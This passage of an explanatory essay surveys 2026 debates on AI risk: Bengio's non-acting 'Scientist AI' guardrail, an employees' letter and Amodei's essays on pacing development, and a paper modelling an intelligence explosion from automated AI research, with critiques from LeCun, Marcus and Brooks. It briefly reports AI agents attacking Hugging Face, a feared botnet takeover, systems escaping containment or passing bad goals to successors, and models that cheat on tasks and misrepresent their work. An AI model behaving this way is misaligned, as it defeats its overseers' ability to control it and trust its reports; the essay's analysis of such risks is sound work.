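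### Bengio's AI that explains but doesn't act

Bengio shares Hinton's worry and has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent but have no goals. He wrote a 2025 paper with colleagues including Michael Cohen, who worked on the theorem about learners that try everything. In it, he argued that a system becomes dangerous when it combines high intelligence with goals and the means to act on them. Companies are building agents that have all three.

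It would have one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain it is. Neither part would be rewarded for what people did with the answers, so the system should have no incentive to influence people. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

He also wants to use such a system as a guardrail for machines that do act. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. Suppose a home robot proposes to pull a patient upright by the wrist. The guardrail gives 90% probability to the theory that her bones are normal, in which case the risk of a fracture is 0.1%, and 10% to the theory that they are brittle, in which case it is 20%. The overall risk is

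0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 2.1%.

With a limit of 1%, the guardrail would block the action. A system that considered only the likeliest explanation would let it go ahead.

The proposal's main weakness is that people can easily turn a good adviser into an agent. Someone could ask which action would best achieve a goal, have a program carry out the answer, and repeat. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do this, since customers pay for work as well as for explanations. A system that never acts also depends on data that others have gathered. If nobody has recorded how much force a particular patient's wrist can take, the guardrail can't remove its uncertainty, but it can recognise it, which would be enough to stop the robot from pulling on the wrist to find out.

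### The employees' letter of July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let companies and countries slow AI development together. They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might make capabilities improve faster than anyone can understand or control. The tools don't yet exist, they said, and each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

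The headline of a CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), goes further than the employees' statement, which asked for the ability to slow down later if necessary. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, in The Decoder, reports that some of the employees disagree about whether using that ability would be wise. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he believed a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, a co-author of the Safety Gym work on constrained robots, hoped that the new controls wouldn't become excessive.

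The statement offers little evidence, but it carries weight because the people who signed it can see unpublished systems. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, three of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", signed it. In 2016 they had preferred to discuss ordinary accidents. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the paper, gave a starker warning in September 2026. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

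### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the companies racing to build advanced AI. In January 2026 he was still criticising "doomerism", by which he meant treating AI risk quasi-religiously and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. By September he wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of systems might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

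Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. In 2023, Amodei had seen little sense in a pause because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now argued that researchers could use the extra time well.

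His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He still opposes a complete stop because authoritarian states might get ahead, he expects great benefits, and he believes safe AI is possible.

Anthropic also adopted a small limit on how fast it develops AI. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would lead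 to dangerously capable systems, in which case the waiting periods would add only 84 days.

Ord gives the rule slightly more credit. If every company obeyed it, the time between generations could never shrink to zero, so a literal runaway would be impossible. But a year contains 26 periods of 14 days, so if each model took no time to build and was twice as capable as the last, capability would still increase 67-million-fold in a year. Häggström is right that the length of the period matters, and 14 days is very short.

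### Do companies have a motive to exaggerate?

Warnings from the heads of AI companies invite suspicion because their companies may benefit. Saying that a product might endanger the world makes it sound powerful, and rules that a rich company can afford may keep smaller rivals out. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and that Musk, who endorsed it, had raised $20 billion for his own AI company. Quartz had described Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement.

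These motives are real, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. They also can't explain the views of Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, or of Bengio, who runs a non-profit. Warnings can also hurt business if they lead to regulation or frighten customers.

The suspicion matters more for evidence than for argument, because anyone can check Good's reasoning or Ord's mathematics, but outsiders can't easily check what happens inside Anthropic. Amodei's claim that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 depends heavily on information from inside the company. Independent evaluators inside the companies would help settle whether the claim is true, so even someone who distrusts Amodei has reason to support that part of his plan.

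### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent version of Good's argument. Its authors include Hinton and Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

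They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. They first point to how much AI research AI already does. Anthropic reported that the share of this research its systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The best systems now finish research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023.

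If AI could do all the work of a top researcher, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million of them, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The 20 million figure is based on estimates by Chan and colleagues that these computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, per day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens for a day's research. The figure could be too high or too low by a factor of about ten.

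The researchers would then improve the software that runs them. With research fully automated, the model is

dA/dt = c·A^(1 + λ − β),

where A is the quality of the software, λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Using averages from earlier research, the authors put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

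4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth would take about five weeks.

This result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. The averages come from three fields of AI research, and in two of them the range of plausible values includes no acceleration. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.6. Ord notes that the standard economic model keeps λ at or below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, progress would slow down very slightly. This is only a rough check, because the two numbers were estimated together.

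Another problem is that the ninth doubling in the calculation takes about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. Developers would have to make most of the improvements without training a new model from scratch, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much they could improve models this way. The calculation also leaves out limits on computing power. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

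The paper acknowledges most of these weaknesses and concludes only that the possibility deserves urgent preparation. It says the gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they are probably approaching it. This is more cautious than Amodei's essay. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided over whether such an explosion is possible.

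The argument about losing control doesn't depend on a full intelligence explosion. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and lose the skill to fix them. A system with bad goals could then pass those goals on to its successors, or escape the computers meant to contain it. Chan and colleagues say that, at the extreme, this could lead to human extinction. GovAI's official summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, lists remedies including a speed limit, isolated research environments and the ability to shut down risky experiments.

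### LeCun and Marcus on language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects a premise behind much of the current alarm, that large language models will lead to human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting text. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as such a model gets from text, and he argues that most knowledge of the physical world was never written down.

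He has also argued that errors build up over the course of an answer, just as the risk of an irreversible accident does over a robot's episodes. If each word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking an answer off course, an answer of 1,000 words would be right only 37% of the time. This is too pessimistic for text, because a model can go back and correct a mistake. Some systems complete research tasks lasting days, which they could hardly do if they couldn't correct their mistakes.

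LeCun's argument about the physical world is more persuasive. In 2022 he predicted that no model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly, but describing the movement is much easier than controlling a hand. Even if he is right about human-level intelligence in general, Chan and colleagues' argument depends only on a system being very good at AI research, and most of that work is done on computers.

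Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, mainly disputes the pace of progress. In a 2022 essay he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall" because larger networks remained unreliable and would need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. His forecast about progress has held up poorly, but his point about reliability has fared better. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that current systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

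Marcus is also worried about AI. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in its development and asked the US Senate to regulate it. An unreliable system can be dangerous well before it is superintelligent, especially if it controls a robot.

### Which warnings need a robot

The table sorts the warnings by what they require. "Free experimentation" means trial and error that nobody has limited.

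| Warning | Does it need a robot body? | Does it need free experimentation? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's roaming machine, 1948 | Yes | Yes |
| Turing's radio talk, 1951 | No | Partly: the machine learns from the results of its choices |
| Good; Hawking, Musk and Gates | No | No |
| The open letter of 2015 | No, though its concerns include self-driving cars and weapons | No |
| The statement of 2023 | No | No |
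| Hinton | No | No |
| Bengio | No, only goals and some means of acting | No |
| The employees' letter and Amodei | No | No |
| Chan and colleagues | No | Yes, but in software: AI systems test changes to AI systems |

Robot injuries and an intelligence explosion need different precautions. Bolting a robot arm to the floor and limiting its force does not prevent an intelligence explosion, and slowing AI research does not make the arm safer for people nearby. The two problems become connected if much more capable AI starts to design or direct robots. Chan and colleagues mention that AI could accelerate robotics, for example to automate chip production, but also note that a system might be superhuman at scientific research while remaining worse than people at handling objects.

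Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects robots to improve slowly. He argues that people see a machine do one impressive thing and assume it has the general competence a person would need to do it. Since 2018 he has published dated predictions about robots and AI and publicly scored them every year, which few of the people warning about AI have done.

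In a 2025 essay, Brooks argued that today's humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands well from videos of people, because human dexterity depends on touch and videos don't record touch. Figure's robots often failed in the company's home trials, which fits his view that useful household robots are hard to build. His argument would be weaker if an intelligence explosion produced far better ways to learn from little data.

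Brooks nevertheless considers large walking robots dangerous now and advises people to stay at least three metres away, because the energy such a robot needs to keep its balance can injure someone when it falls. If he is right about touch, robots will have to get much of the missing data by handling objects themselves, and home-care robots will have to handle people too.
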